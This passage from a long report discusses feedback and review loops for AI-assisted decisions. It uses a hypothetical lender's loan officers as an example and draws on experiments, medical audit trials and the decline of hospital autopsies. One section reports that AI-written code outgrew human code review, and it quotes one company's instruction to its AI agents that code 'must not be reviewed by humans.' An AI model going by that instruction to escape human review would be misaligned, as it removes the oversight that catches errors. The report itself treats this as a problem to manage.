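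How long the damage lasts depends partly on the system's stated confidence when it was wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and immediately learned the result. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with stated confidence between 70% and 100%. For another group, the same five answers were all right, with stated confidence between 10% and 40%. A control group saw the AI behave normally throughout.

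The confident mistakes cut the average bet from 7 cents to 5. Participants earned 4.0 cents per question afterwards, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.2 in the group that saw the underconfident answers. The mistrust also spread from one subject to another. When the AI made confident mistakes only on trivia or only on mathematics, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other.

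Over the last 20 questions, participants who had seen the AI make five confident mistakes judged its answers correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the control group. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had largely recovered, but their confidence had not, and they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8. A summary of their own recent record might have helped, though Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't test one.

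Some of that caution was sensible, because participants couldn't know that the errors were over. The experiment also made the errors unusually surprising, because until then every answer with confidence above 55% had been right and every answer below 45% had been wrong. Participants had a nearly perfect rule and then saw it fail five times in a row. The AI was also underconfident in normal operation by this report's definition, since its stated confidence averaged about 57% and it was right 70% of the time. The whole session took about seven minutes, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction.

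The lender has an advantage over the experimenters because it can explain its corrections. When it finds that the 4% forecasts should have been 6%, it can tell officers which loans the error affected, what it changed in the model, and how the corrected model performed on old files. Without this explanation, officers may keep adding their own safety margin.

### Better models that make new mistakes

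Even officers who know where a system fails can misjudge it after an update. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned that a model's predictions are reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with one that is more accurate overall but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

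They tested this in a game in which online workers sorted objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay to have the correct answer computed, which meant they earned nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where it failed, such as on blue squares. Halfway through 150 objects, some workers got a version that was right 85% of the time.

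The arithmetic for 100 objects shows what can happen. A worker who knows that Marvin fails on the 20 blue squares accepts its other 80 answers and earns 320 cents. Suppose the new version gets all the blue squares right but fails on 15 other objects. A worker who keeps the old habit now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns

$$65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20 \text{ cents}.$$

If the 15 errors had all been among the blue squares, the same habit would still have earned 320 cents, and the worker could have raised that to 340 by learning which blue squares were now safe.

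The experiment showed the same pattern, with smaller effects. Compared with teams that got no update, teams did worse when the update made Marvin more accurate but introduced new kinds of error, and better when it only removed errors. Performance stabilized again as workers learned the new pattern, but they saw the result after every object. Loan officers could misunderstand a new model for a year before the first full set of outcomes came in.

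Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}} .$$

They simulated updates on real data, including a set of loans. A simple credit model trained on 200 cases had an AUROC of 0.72, and one trained on 5,000 had 0.77, but the better model got only 66% of the old one's correct answers right. For a model predicting deaths in hospital, the figure was 40%. A model trained on 200 cases is a crude starting point, so an update from one well-trained model to another would probably turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones.

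Developers can reduce the disruption during training. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty to the usual one for errors, and it applies only to cases the old model got right:

$$\text{total penalty} = \text{ordinary penalty} + \lambda \times \text{penalty on cases the old model got right} .$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct predictions. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. A company that buys its model can't set $\lambda$, but it can compare the two versions on old cases before the switch and tell its staff where the new one is worse. When the lender runs saved applications through model 3.0, it should look for groups of borrowers whose defaults model 2.3 forecasts well but model 3.0 doesn't, and give officers a list of those groups on launch day.

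### What feedback has achieved in medicine

The largest body of evidence on giving professionals their own results comes from health care, where the practice is called audit and feedback. Someone measures how often a doctor or team follows a recommended practice, compares the figure with a standard and sends them the result. *Audit and feedback*, a review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials up to June 2020, most of them about doctors' prescribing or test-ordering.

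Across the 177 studies that allowed a direct comparison with no feedback, the average gain was 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If 60 patients in 100 were receiving the recommended treatment, a gain of that size would raise the number to about 66. The median gain was only 2.7 points, because the average gives larger studies more weight and a minority of large gains pulls it up. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the studies showed no gain or a loss.

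These trials measured professional practice rather than calibration. A doctor who learns that they prescribe too many antibiotics knows to prescribe fewer, but an officer who learns that their estimates are too low has to change how sure they feel. The medical trials didn't measure how well feedback does that, so they are more useful as a guide to presenting results so that busy people act on them.

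Cochrane found that feedback had larger effects when it covered the individual's own work and not just the team's, compared the recipient's performance with that of top performers or a benchmark, involved a respected local colleague the recipient already knew, and came with a specific action plan. Effects were also larger where initial performance was poor. Conversation worked better than written feedback alone. Comparing recipients with the average of all peers made no significant difference, and neither did the number of measures in the report.

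Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they share the weakness of Berger and colleagues' comparison. For example, teams that recruit a local colleague may also run better programmes in other ways. The evidence is firmer for comparison with peers and for designs that help people pick out and act on the most important problems, because some trials tested feedback with and without each of these.

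*Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes trials in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, where a programme that included quarterly reports cut high-risk prescribing from 7.2% to 5.2%. The programme did not improve diabetes control, which also depends on what patients do. Similarly, an officer's default rate depends on borrowers' luck, but the officer fully controls their own estimates.

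A French trial comes closer to a review loop because it showed surgeons their patients' outcomes. Half of its 40 surgical departments received quarterly control charts of complications and deaths, and a trained colleague in each led discussions of them. Major complications fell by 0.9 percentage points compared with the other departments. Surgical complications usually appear within weeks, so the result may not apply to decisions whose outcomes take longer to appear. The trial also tested the charts and discussions together, so their effects can't be separated.

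Ivers and Foy also warn that people may manipulate whatever a report measures. An officer could look well calibrated by estimating 6% for every borrower, or get the lowest default rate by refusing anyone slightly doubtful. The lender should therefore report both each officer's calibration and how well they rank borrowers. It should compare officers with those whose estimates were most accurate, rather than those with the lowest default rates. It should choose this comparison group using the previous year's loans, since the best figures in any one year are partly due to luck.

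### A feedback report for one loan officer

The invented report below covers an officer who approved 1,200 loans between April 2025 and March 2026, all of which had reached their judging date by the end of March 2027. It follows several suggestions that Ivers and Foy pass on, including putting the main message next to the figures, using one comparison, mentioning what went well, and asking for one specific change. The last column of the table gives the range that the number of defaults would fall within 95% of the time if the officer's estimates were right.

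> **Your loan estimates, April 2025 to March 2026**
>
> You expected 42 defaults and there were 72. Of the 30 extra defaults, the part you can change is the 13 that came from just 60 loans to long-standing customers.

| Loans you approved | Number | Defaults you expected | Actual defaults | Range if your estimates were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your estimate was below 3% | 700 | 14 | 21 | 7–22 |
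| Your estimate was 3% to 6% | 300 | 12 | 18 | 6–19 |
| Above 6%: long-standing customers the system suggested refusing | 60 | 5 | 18 | 1–9 |
| Above 6%: employer confirmed a return to full hours, and the system suggested refusing | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0–6 |
| Above 6%: all others | 100 | 8 | 12 | 3–14 |
| All | 1,200 | 42 | 72 | 30–55 |

> Your estimates held up when you called an employer and confirmed a return to full hours. There are only 40 of these loans, but we'd like you to keep making the calls. You also rank borrowers well: about 69% of the time, you gave a borrower who defaulted a higher estimate than one who repaid. Most of the extra defaults on your other loans match a fault in model 2.3, which forecast too few defaults for every officer. Model 3.0 replaced it in September 2026 and has forecast the right total on old files, so we ask you not to add a margin of your own to its figures.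 On 14 November 2025, the system forecast a 14% chance of default for one loan and suggested refusal. You estimated 8% and approved it, writing: "Customer for eleven years, never missed a payment." The loan defaulted in June 2026. A reviewer who didn't know that read the saved file and noticed that the overdraft had grown in each of the last three bank statements, so the system's warning was reasonable. We'd like you to change how far you lower an estimate because of a customer's history. Your defaults were 1.7 times your estimates, compared with 1.3 times for the four officers with the most accurate estimates the year before. We can't yet tell how accurate your estimates are before you see the system's forecast, because we have them for only 120 of these loans. You expected 5 defaults and there were 8, which could easily be chance. Until the end of July, when a long-standing customer has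 a forecast above 10%, we'd like you to read the last three bank statements before you lower it, and to write down what in them supports your figure. Ana from your team will go through five of these files with you on Thursday 15 April, and we'd like you to bring any you think we have judged wrongly.

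## How often to review

The sample feedback report covered a full year of the officer's loans. The lender could send such a report every month or every week, since software does most of the preparation, but it first has to separate three intervals: the twelve months a loan takes to show whether it was a good risk, the time between reports to the officer, and the time between changes to the system's forecasts. The last two need not be the same.

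Reporting more often hardly shortens the officer's wait. If each report covers the loans that have reached their judging date since the last one, an outcome waits half an interval on average before the officer sees it. The officer therefore learns how a decision turned out an average of 12.1 months after making it with weekly reports, 13.5 months with quarterly reports and 18 months with yearly reports. Most experiments on feedback frequency used tasks in which the outcome is known within minutes or days, so frequent reports did deliver feedback much sooner.

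### Weekly and monthly reports to repair contractors

The best evidence from real work comes from Multiasistencia, a Spanish company that arranges home repairs for insurers. *The Performance Effect of Feedback Frequency and Detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2017) describes a field experiment with 800 of the company's plumbers, masons, painters and other contractors. The company asked customers to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the service, and counted anyone who answered 6 or below as a "detractor". Contractors with few enough detractors in a month earned a bonus of €0.70 per repair.

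For three months in 2013, each contractor received one of four kinds of report, chosen at random. Reports came weekly or monthly and gave either the number of detractors or a list of the jobs that produced them. Managers strongly preferred faster reports and allowed only a quarter of the contractors to get monthly ones. The figures below come from the March 2016 manuscript and may differ slightly from the published ones.

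| Report | Contractors | Detractors in the four months before | Detractors during the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly number (control group) | 98 | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Monthly list | 104 | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| Weekly number | 294 | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Weekly list | 291 | 14.5% | 11.2% |

All four groups improved, perhaps because the bonus was new. The group with monthly lists improved by 3.4 percentage points more than the control group, a statistically significant difference. The weekly groups improved by 1.4 and 0.9 points more than the control group, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

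These results are stronger evidence for monthly lists over monthly numbers than for monthly lists over weekly lists. The gap between the two list groups was clear during the experiment (p = 0.006), but after adjusting for each group's earlier performance, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on the method. The weekly lists may also have helped a little, since the 95% interval for their effect relative to the control group runs from an improvement of about 3.8 points to a decline of 2.0.

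Casas-Arce and colleagues think that contractors paid too much attention to their latest report. A contractor who remembered every report would learn at least as much from four weekly lists as from one monthly list, but one who considered only the latest would learn from a week's work instead of a month's. The average contractor had about 15 surveyed jobs a month, or three or four a week. If 10% of a contractor's customers were detractors, about two-thirds of the weekly reports would list none, and the contractor might conclude that nothing needed to change.

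The bonus also depended on finishing repairs on time and scheduling them with a hand-held device. The four groups did equally well on both. Contractors could already see whether they had done both, so the reports gave them no new information about either.

### Whether contractors had given up on the bonus

The bonus rules might also explain why weekly reports did no better. A contractor with fewer than 30 repairs in a month lost the satisfaction bonus after a single detractor. Contractors who learned of a detractor from a first weekly report could sensibly stop trying for the rest of the month, while those who got monthly reports wouldn't know they had lost the bonus.

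To test this, the researchers looked at the first week of each month, when the count of detractors reset and nobody had a reason to give up. Contractors with weekly reports still did worse than the control group if they had had a detractor in the last week of the previous month, and about as well if they hadn't. That fits an overreaction to the latest report, though the differences between the groups after a bad week were not jointly significant (p = 0.14).

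Some contractors also appeared to give up. Those with weekly reports who had a detractor in the first week did worse in the following weeks than similar members of the control group. Casas-Arce and colleagues accept that this may have contributed but argue that it was not the main cause.

A bad report might also have discouraged contractors. The researchers reasoned that discouraged contractors would all do somewhat worse, while those who drew hasty conclusions would change their methods, some for the better and some for the worse. Contractors with weekly reports did have more varied results after a week with a detractor (a variance of 0.053, compared with 0.038 after a week without one), but contractors with monthly reports did not. This is a weak test, because detractors are uncommon and any rise in their number also tends to raise the variance.

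When the experiment ended, the company gave everyone monthly lists, and the differences between the groups disappeared over the next four months. *When Less (Frequent) Is More*, published in Strategic Finance, cautions that the best interval depends on the work, and that people may learn less from monthly reports when tasks take longer or come up less often. The lender should therefore pay more attention to how many outcomes a report contains than to whether it comes out monthly.

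### Reacting to random changes

*Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports a similar tendency to overreact in four earlier laboratory experiments on managing stock. More frequent feedback lowered performance when results contained random noise. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first experiment, in which 76 students ran a shop selling a perishable product. Some ordered stock and saw their results every day, others once or twice a week. Everyone eventually saw the same daily sales figures, but the students who saw them daily made less profit, especially when demand varied widely.

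A made-up example shows how reacting to recent results can lose money. Suppose a shop buys an item for \$3 and sells it for \$12, and daily demand is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. Stocking one more item pays if the chance of selling it is above 3/12, or 25%. The chance that demand will reach $q$ is $(100-q)/100$, so the best order is the $q$ that solves

$$\frac{100-q}{100} = \frac{3}{12}, \qquad q = 75 .$$

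Ordering 75 every day earns about \$338 a day on average. A manager who orders the amount customers wanted the day before earns only \$250, because yesterday's demand doesn't predict today's.

The students with daily reports also placed daily orders, so they had more opportunities to act on each random change. That experiment can't separate the effect of seeing results often from the effect of deciding often. Loan officers decide many times a day however often the lender reports to them, so they could act on every report immediately. An officer whose loans have a true default rate of 6% will see ten or more defaults in a month about once a year, and two or fewer about once every 18 months. An officer who received monthly reports would be tempted to become stricter after a month with many defaults and more lenient after a month with few, though neither is evidence that the true rate has changed.

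Frequent feedback can help when changes in the results aren't just random. In *Reward and Feedback in the Control over Dynamic Events*, Osman, Glass and colleagues (2017) asked people to keep the output of a changing system close to a target. Some saw the output after every attempt, others only after every fifth. Those who saw it less often did worse, although earlier studies had suggested they would do better. One likely reason is that the output depended partly on what participants had just done, so they could use each result to choose their next move. The shop's customers, by contrast, bought random amounts regardless of what the student had learned.

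*The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance* (Lam, DeRue and colleagues, 2011) found that more feedback helped up to a point and then did harm, an inverted U. According to SmartBrief's *How much feedback is too much?*, participants spent 70 minutes on a defence simulation and received feedback 2, 4, 7 or 14 times, or from once every 35 minutes to once every five. Very frequent feedback reduced the effort people put into the task. The pattern also depended on how positive their mood was. The result is a reason to expect that reading reports will take some attention away from the work, but a lender can't use the best frequency in a 70-minute game to decide how often to report on year-old loans.

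None of these experiments tested advice from an AI system or measured calibration, so they are indirect evidence about how often officers should see the record of their own and the system's estimates.

### Repeated feedback in medical trials

Cochrane's review of audit and feedback in health care found that trials with repeated feedback had smaller effects, contrary to what the reviewers expected. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* notes that an earlier edition, covering 140 trials, found larger effects when feedback was given more than once. Both findings come from comparing trials that may have differed in ways other than frequency, so the smaller effects do not show that repetition does harm.

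For example, researchers may repeat feedback mainly when they are trying to change stubborn habits. Suppose repetition always adds two percentage points to the improvement:

| Habit | Gain from one report | Gain from repeated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to change | 8 points | 10 points |
| Hard to change | 2 points | 4 points |

If 80% of the trials with one report concern easy habits and 80% of those with repeated reports concern hard ones, the average gain is 6.8 points with one report and 5.2 with repeated reports. Repetition would then seem to reduce the benefit, even though it helped in every case. Cochrane adjusted for people's initial performance and for the number of other interventions that accompanied the feedback, but neither fully captures how hard a habit is to change.

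The comparison also gives little evidence on whether weekly reports are better than monthly ones. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* examined 62 studies from the earlier edition. People received feedback only once in 29 of them, repeatedly but less than monthly in 19, and at least monthly in 11. "Repeated" feedback was therefore usually less frequent than in the Spanish experiment. Researchers would have to assign the frequency at random to learn whether a doctor should get four reports a year or twelve.

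### The case for speed

Slower reports also have drawbacks. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to distrust a bad AI adviser when they saw the right answer after each conversation. Delay makes it harder to work out which step in a decision went wrong, and an officer who hears nothing for a year will probably repeat the same mistake many times.

Some researchers have found that delaying feedback can improve later performance. *How the timing of performance feedback impacts incentive-based individual performance*, a 2011 dissertation, varied how soon people received feedback in one period of a task and gave them none in the next. Immediate feedback helped them at the time but made them less inclined to look for opportunities to learn. People who received feedback after an intermediate delay did best in the second period, while a long delay hurt performance in both.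 Smith and Kimball (2010) describe a related effect in memory research, where people often did better on a later test if they had waited for the answers to the first one. In some of the early experiments, the wait was only a few seconds.

These findings give the lender no reason to welcome a twelve-month delay. It also cannot assume that less frequent feedback makes learning last longer. Researchers who study physical skills widely accept that the effect of feedback frequency depends on when they test people, but *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found no significant difference between the results of immediate tests and tests about a day later.

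How quickly an officer needs to hear about a case depends on how much that case can prove. A forged payslip proves on its own that a check failed, so waiting for the yearly report would only let more forgeries through. A single default is almost no evidence about the quality of the officer's estimate, and hearing of it immediately would tempt the officer to read too much into it, like the students who saw yesterday's sales.

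### How long an officer's report needs to cover

To decide how long a report should cover, the lender can divide the number of outcomes it needs by the number that arrive each month:

$$\text{months needed} = \frac{\text{outcomes needed}}{\text{outcomes per month}} .$$

It takes about 850 matured loans to tell a 6% default rate from a 4% forecast. The lender as a whole, with 1,500 loans maturing each month, collects that many in 17 days. An officer with 100 a month needs eight and a half months. The next table applies the formula behind the 850 figure to reports covering shorter and longer periods for that officer. The chances in the table are approximate, especially for the one-month report.

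| Period covered | Loans | Margin of error in the default rate | Chance of detecting that 4% should be 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | ±4.7 points | 22% |
| 3 months | 300 | ±2.7 points | 44% |
| 6 months | 600 | ±1.9 points | 67% |
| 8.5 months | 850 | ±1.6 points | 80% |
| 12 months | 1,200 | ±1.3 points | 90% |

A weekly report would be almost useless because it would cover only about 23 loans. Even at the true 6% default rate, about one week in four would have no defaults.

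Larger errors show up sooner. If the officer's borrowers were defaulting at 8% instead of 4%, about 235 loans would be enough, which would take ten weeks to collect. The lender should therefore decide how large an error it wants to catch before setting the review interval. An officer with only 30 loans a month would need more than two years to collect 850 outcomes, so the lender would do better to combine several officers' results or test judgements that go wrong more often.

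The lender could also send quarterly reports that each cover the latest twelve months. An officer who looked only at the newest report would still see a full year of results. But 900 of the 1,200 loans in each report would also have been in the previous one. An officer who saw the same problem in four reports in a row might think the lender had found it four times, so each report should show how many of its loans are new.

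However often the lender reports, it can't tell quickly whether the officer has improved. Suppose the officer starts reading long-standing customers' bank statements in April 2027. The first loans made that way reach their judging date in April 2028, and a twelve-month report won't consist entirely of such loans until the end of March 2029. From the start, though, the lender can count how often the officer reads the statements and measure how far the officer still lowers the system's forecasts for these customers. These figures show whether the officer's behaviour has changed, but not whether their estimates have become more accurate.

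### How often to update the system

The system uses the outcomes of all 1,500 loans a month, so the lender can correct the forecasts more often than it can assess one officer. But frequent updates can adjust the forecasts to random changes. Suppose the true default rate is rising by 0.1 percentage points a month, and each update sets the average forecast to the default rate among the loans judged since the previous update. Those loans are at least a year old, and each correction stays in use until the next update.

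| Updates | Average age of the evidence while in use | Error because the rate has risen | Margin of chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 13 months | 1.3 points | ±1.2 points |
| Quarterly | 15 months | 1.5 points | ±0.7 points |
| Twice a year | 18 months | 1.8 points | ±0.5 points |
| Yearly | 24 months | 2.4 points | ±0.3 points |

Updating quarterly instead of yearly removes 0.9 points of error, while updating monthly removes only another 0.2 and makes the forecasts noticeably less stable. If the default rate isn't changing, more frequent updates remove none of this error, and basing each correction on fewer loans only adds noise. The lender could instead update every month using the latest three months of outcomes, which would reduce the error to 1.4 points without widening the margin. But officers would then have to adjust to new forecasts twelve times a year.

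Even monthly updates leave most of the error, because it comes from the twelve-month wait for outcomes. To reduce it further, the lender would need earlier evidence, such as the number of defaults after six months. That number can mislead, so it is a better reason to investigate than to change the forecasts automatically.

The lender could also wait for a cumulative-sum chart to raise an alarm and update only then. If the true rate is 6% and the forecast is 4%, each loan raises the chart's total by an average of

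$$0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.04} + 0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.96} \approx 0.0045,$$

or about 6.8 for a month's 1,500 loans. With the threshold set at 5, the lender would have roughly a two-thirds chance of an alarm after the first month of such outcomes, and better than a 90% chance by the second. If the forecasts were right, false alarms would be at least 148 months apart on average. A lender of this size can therefore afford a stricter threshold than the branch that used 3.

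A chart of the lender's total can miss errors that cancel out between types of borrower. A chart designed to detect a rise in the default rate from 4% to 6% will also be slow to detect a smaller rise and won't detect a fall. The lender therefore also needs regular reviews by type of borrower and a second chart to detect falls.

A fixed schedule can also fail on its own. In Xu's analysis of US mortgages, yearly retraining did not delay the alarm about the overall forecast level. It makes sense for the lender to check the chart every month, review each type of borrower every quarter, and change the forecasts only when one of these checks finds an error large enough to matter. Changing a single adjustment this often is reasonable, but re-estimating every weight in the model takes more data and may introduce new kinds of error that officers have to learn.

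A company that rents a language model should rerun its private cases as soon as the vendor changes the version, even if it finished a scheduled review the week before.

### A timetable for the lender

The following timetable is an inference from the lender's arithmetic and the experiments on feedback frequency, not a tested result.

| When | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | The officer concerned and the team that runs the system | Any severe error that one case can prove, such as a forged document, a serious breach of lending rules or a software fault |
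| Every month | The team that runs the system | The cumulative-sum charts for about 1,500 newly judged loans, and early defaults compared with those of older loans at the same age |
| Every quarter | All officers | The system's forecasts compared with about 4,500 outcomes, by type of borrower, with an explanation of any correction |
| Every quarter | Each officer | Progress on the one change that the officer's last yearly report asked for |
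| Every year | Each officer | The officer's own calibration and ranking over about 1,200 loans, followed by a conversation |
| When the model changes | All officers and the team that runs the system | The new version's results on old files, including the borrowers for whom it does worse |

The same-day alerts need a strict rule, or the team will keep getting them for ordinary defaults. A fault such as giving an applicant somebody else's forecast qualifies, even if the loan is small. A large loss doesn't qualify by itself, because a sound decision can lose a lot of money. If a fault might affect other applications, the team should stop using the forecasts until it has found the cause.

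The team that sees monthly results can overreact to them as easily as an officer can. It should set the chart's threshold in advance and leave the forecasts unchanged when a month looks bad but the chart stays below it.

Judgements can be reviewed more often when their answers arrive sooner. The lender calls 200 employers a month to check applicants' stated incomes, which gives each of its roughly 15 officers about 13 answers a month. An officer who always gave the same level of confidence would need about four months to collect the 50 answers that can reveal overconfidence. Officers who vary their confidence would need longer, but they could still get a useful summary of their income judgements well before one of their default estimates.

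A bank with several hundred officers could test the timetable by randomly assigning them to receive reports on their own estimates either quarterly or yearly, then comparing the two groups' calibration on new loans. Every report would cover the latest twelve months. The lender's 15 officers are too few for such a trial. Even a large bank would wait at least two years for the result, because the yearly group would get its first report after a year and the loans made after that would take another year to mature.

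## What review costs, why it is cut, and what has kept it going

To follow its timetable, the lender needs people to run the charts, call employers and talk to officers, and it has to pay them before it knows whether they will find anything. The table shows the cost of one year of the loop. The prices are invented, based on paying an analyst \$120,000 a year and everyone else \$60 an hour.

| Part of the loop | Work | Yearly cost |
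|---|---|---|
| Saving files, linking them to the payment ledger and running the charts | A quarter of an analyst's time | $30,000 |
| Officers' first answers on 200 applications a month | About 12 hours a month | $8,600 |
| Calls to check stated incomes | 200 a month, 20 minutes each | $48,000 |
| Expert grades for refusal letters | 300 a year, 10 minutes each | $3,000 |
| Yearly reports and conversations | 15 officers, 10 hours each | $9,000 |
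| Approving 25 refused applicants a month at random | Default losses, less $556 earned on each repaid loan | $167,000 |

The total is about \$265,000, and the random approvals account for well over half of it. Most of the rest pays for people's time. Linking decisions to outcomes is cheap for the lender because it owns both sets of records. To learn whether a discharged patient fell ill again, a hospital may need records from another hospital or a national registry, which takes agreements as well as software.

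The table leaves out legal exposure because nobody can price it in advance. Once the lender records that its forecasts have been too low for self-employed borrowers since March, a regulator or a borrower's lawyer may ask to see the document. The danger is greatest if the lender found the error and did nothing. The same document could help a lender that corrected the error promptly, but a cautious manager may still prefer not to have it.

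### Why cutting review is tempting

A manager who stops everything except the random approvals saves about \$99,000 this year, which appears in one team's budget. Any harm appears later in the lending department's losses, where it is hard to separate from the effects of a weak economy. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the forecasts go seriously wrong. The chance of three years without such a failure is $0.8^3$, or 51%, so the manager has about an even chance of looking right for that long. Even if the forecasts went wrong the day after the cut, the loans affected would take a year to reach their judging date.

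The benefit of review is hard to see even when the loop works. If the lender catches a fault early, its accounts show a small loss but not the larger one it avoided. After several quiet years, the reviewers seem to be spending money to confirm that everything is fine. That can be a good reason to spend less, but only if the lender was checking during those years.

### When work grows faster than review

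An organisation can also lose its reviews without deciding to cut them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go into the product. This check is a prior approval rather than a review of outcomes, but both depend on the scarce time of people who can recognise a mistake.

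The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company approached its target after ten months. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

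The count of merged pull requests recorded the gain in output and none of the loss of human review.

The same data could support the view that the old reviews were wasteful. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Programmers also have to notice a fault before they undo the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code closely.

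AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar changes by the same developers. It is less clear whether they need more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no increase, while *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds.

Tired reviewers may skim changes or skip them, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The paper also quotes an instruction that one company, StrongDM, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." That is at least a decision somebody can later reverse, whereas nobody chooses which changes go unread when reviewers run out of time. The paper recommends deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, tracking code that people no longer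 check, and setting targets for review alongside targets for output.

### The decline of the hospital autopsy

The hospital autopsy is the best-documented review loop that organisations have allowed to decline. It establishes the cause of death after the doctors have made their diagnosis, and largely independently of it. Doctors who hear the result can learn whether they were right, even when they had no doubt.

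A generation before the 1990s, American hospitals autopsied 40% to 50% of non-forensic deaths. By 1994 the rate was below 6%, according to *Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004). Figures from the US National Center for Health Statistics, cited in *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care*, also fell, from 19.3% in 1972 to 8.5% in 2007, but they include coroners' cases as well, so they are not directly comparable. In one survey in Louisiana, 63% of hospitals had done no autopsies in a year.

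Autopsies declined for several reasons. The body that accredits American hospitals dropped its minimum autopsy rate in the early 1970s, and most medical specialties stopped requiring trainees to learn from autopsies. Young doctors then had little practice asking grieving families for permission. In HealthDay's *Dearth of Autopsies Reported*, Shojania explains that hospitals don't get paid for autopsies, and that many pathologists see them as taking time from tests that could help living patients.

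Shojania thinks the most important cause of the decline in autopsies may be doctors' belief that modern tests have made them unnecessary in all but extraordinary cases. People often cite fear of lawsuits too, since an autopsy can give a family evidence of a mistake, but Shojania doesn't include it among the main causes.

In 2019 the US government removed one of the remaining rules, which had required hospitals that treat Medicare patients to attempt an autopsy after unusual deaths and in cases of legal or educational interest. CMS (2019), the agency that runs Medicare, listed the removal among changes to its hospital rules, which took effect on 29 November (Federal Register, *Regulatory Provisions to Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction*, 2019). According to ASCP (2019), a pathologists' society that opposed the decision, the agency said it was deferring to state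 laws. In a joint letter with other organisations, the College of American Pathologists (2019) predicted that autopsy rates would fall further.

The old rule had probably done little to keep autopsies going. It required hospitals only to try to obtain them, and the national rate was already below 6% a quarter-century before the agency removed the rule.

### What autopsies still found

Doctors were partly right that diagnosis had improved. Shojania's team reviewed 53 sets of autopsies covering four decades and estimated that major missed diagnoses had become about a fifth less common each decade, and those that might have affected survival about a third less common. But the team estimated that if an American hospital of the early 2000s had autopsied everyone who died there, at least 8% of the autopsies would have revealed a major missed diagnosis, and about 4% would have revealed one that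 might have affected survival.

Autopsies that hospitals actually performed revealed more. Across the 53 sets, the median rate of major missed diagnoses was 23.5%. Doctors often explained such figures by saying that they requested autopsies only for puzzling cases. If that were the whole explanation, a hospital that examined nearly everyone should find far fewer surprises. Shojania, Burton and colleagues, in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, compare three intensive care units:

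| Intensive care unit in | Deaths followed by an autopsy | Autopsies revealing an important missed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8% | 39% |
| France | 53% | 32% |
| Belgium | 93% | 26% |

The rate of surprises falls only a little. Three units can differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak by itself. But in several other studies, doctors tried to predict which autopsies would reveal something important, and showed little or no ability to do so. An organisation that reviews only the cases its staff find doubtful is relying on them to make the same kind of prediction.

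Having few autopsies also makes doctors look more accurate than they are. In one study of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, doctors had diagnosed 77 cases while the patient was alive, and autopsies revealed six more. The doctors therefore seemed to have caught

$$\frac{77}{77+6} = 93\% .$$

But the hospital had done autopsies on only 14% of the patients who died. If missed cases were equally common among the others, there would have been 6/0.14, or about 43, in total. That is too many, because doctors do have some success in choosing the right cases. Shojania and colleagues estimated that a hospital with a 14% autopsy rate would find major errors in 26% of its autopsies, compared with 10% if it examined everyone. Multiplying 43 by 10/26 leaves about 16.5 missed cases:

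$$\frac{77}{77+16.5} = 82\% .$$

The doctors had missed about 18% of cases, not 7%. For tuberculosis, the same method lowered the estimated detection rate from 96% to 83%, with a plausible range from 42% to 91%. The range is wide because each case found at autopsy represents many others when a hospital does few autopsies. The method also assumes that the general pattern of missed diagnoses applies to each disease. But Shojania and colleagues counted every diagnosis made during life as correct, which favours the doctors.

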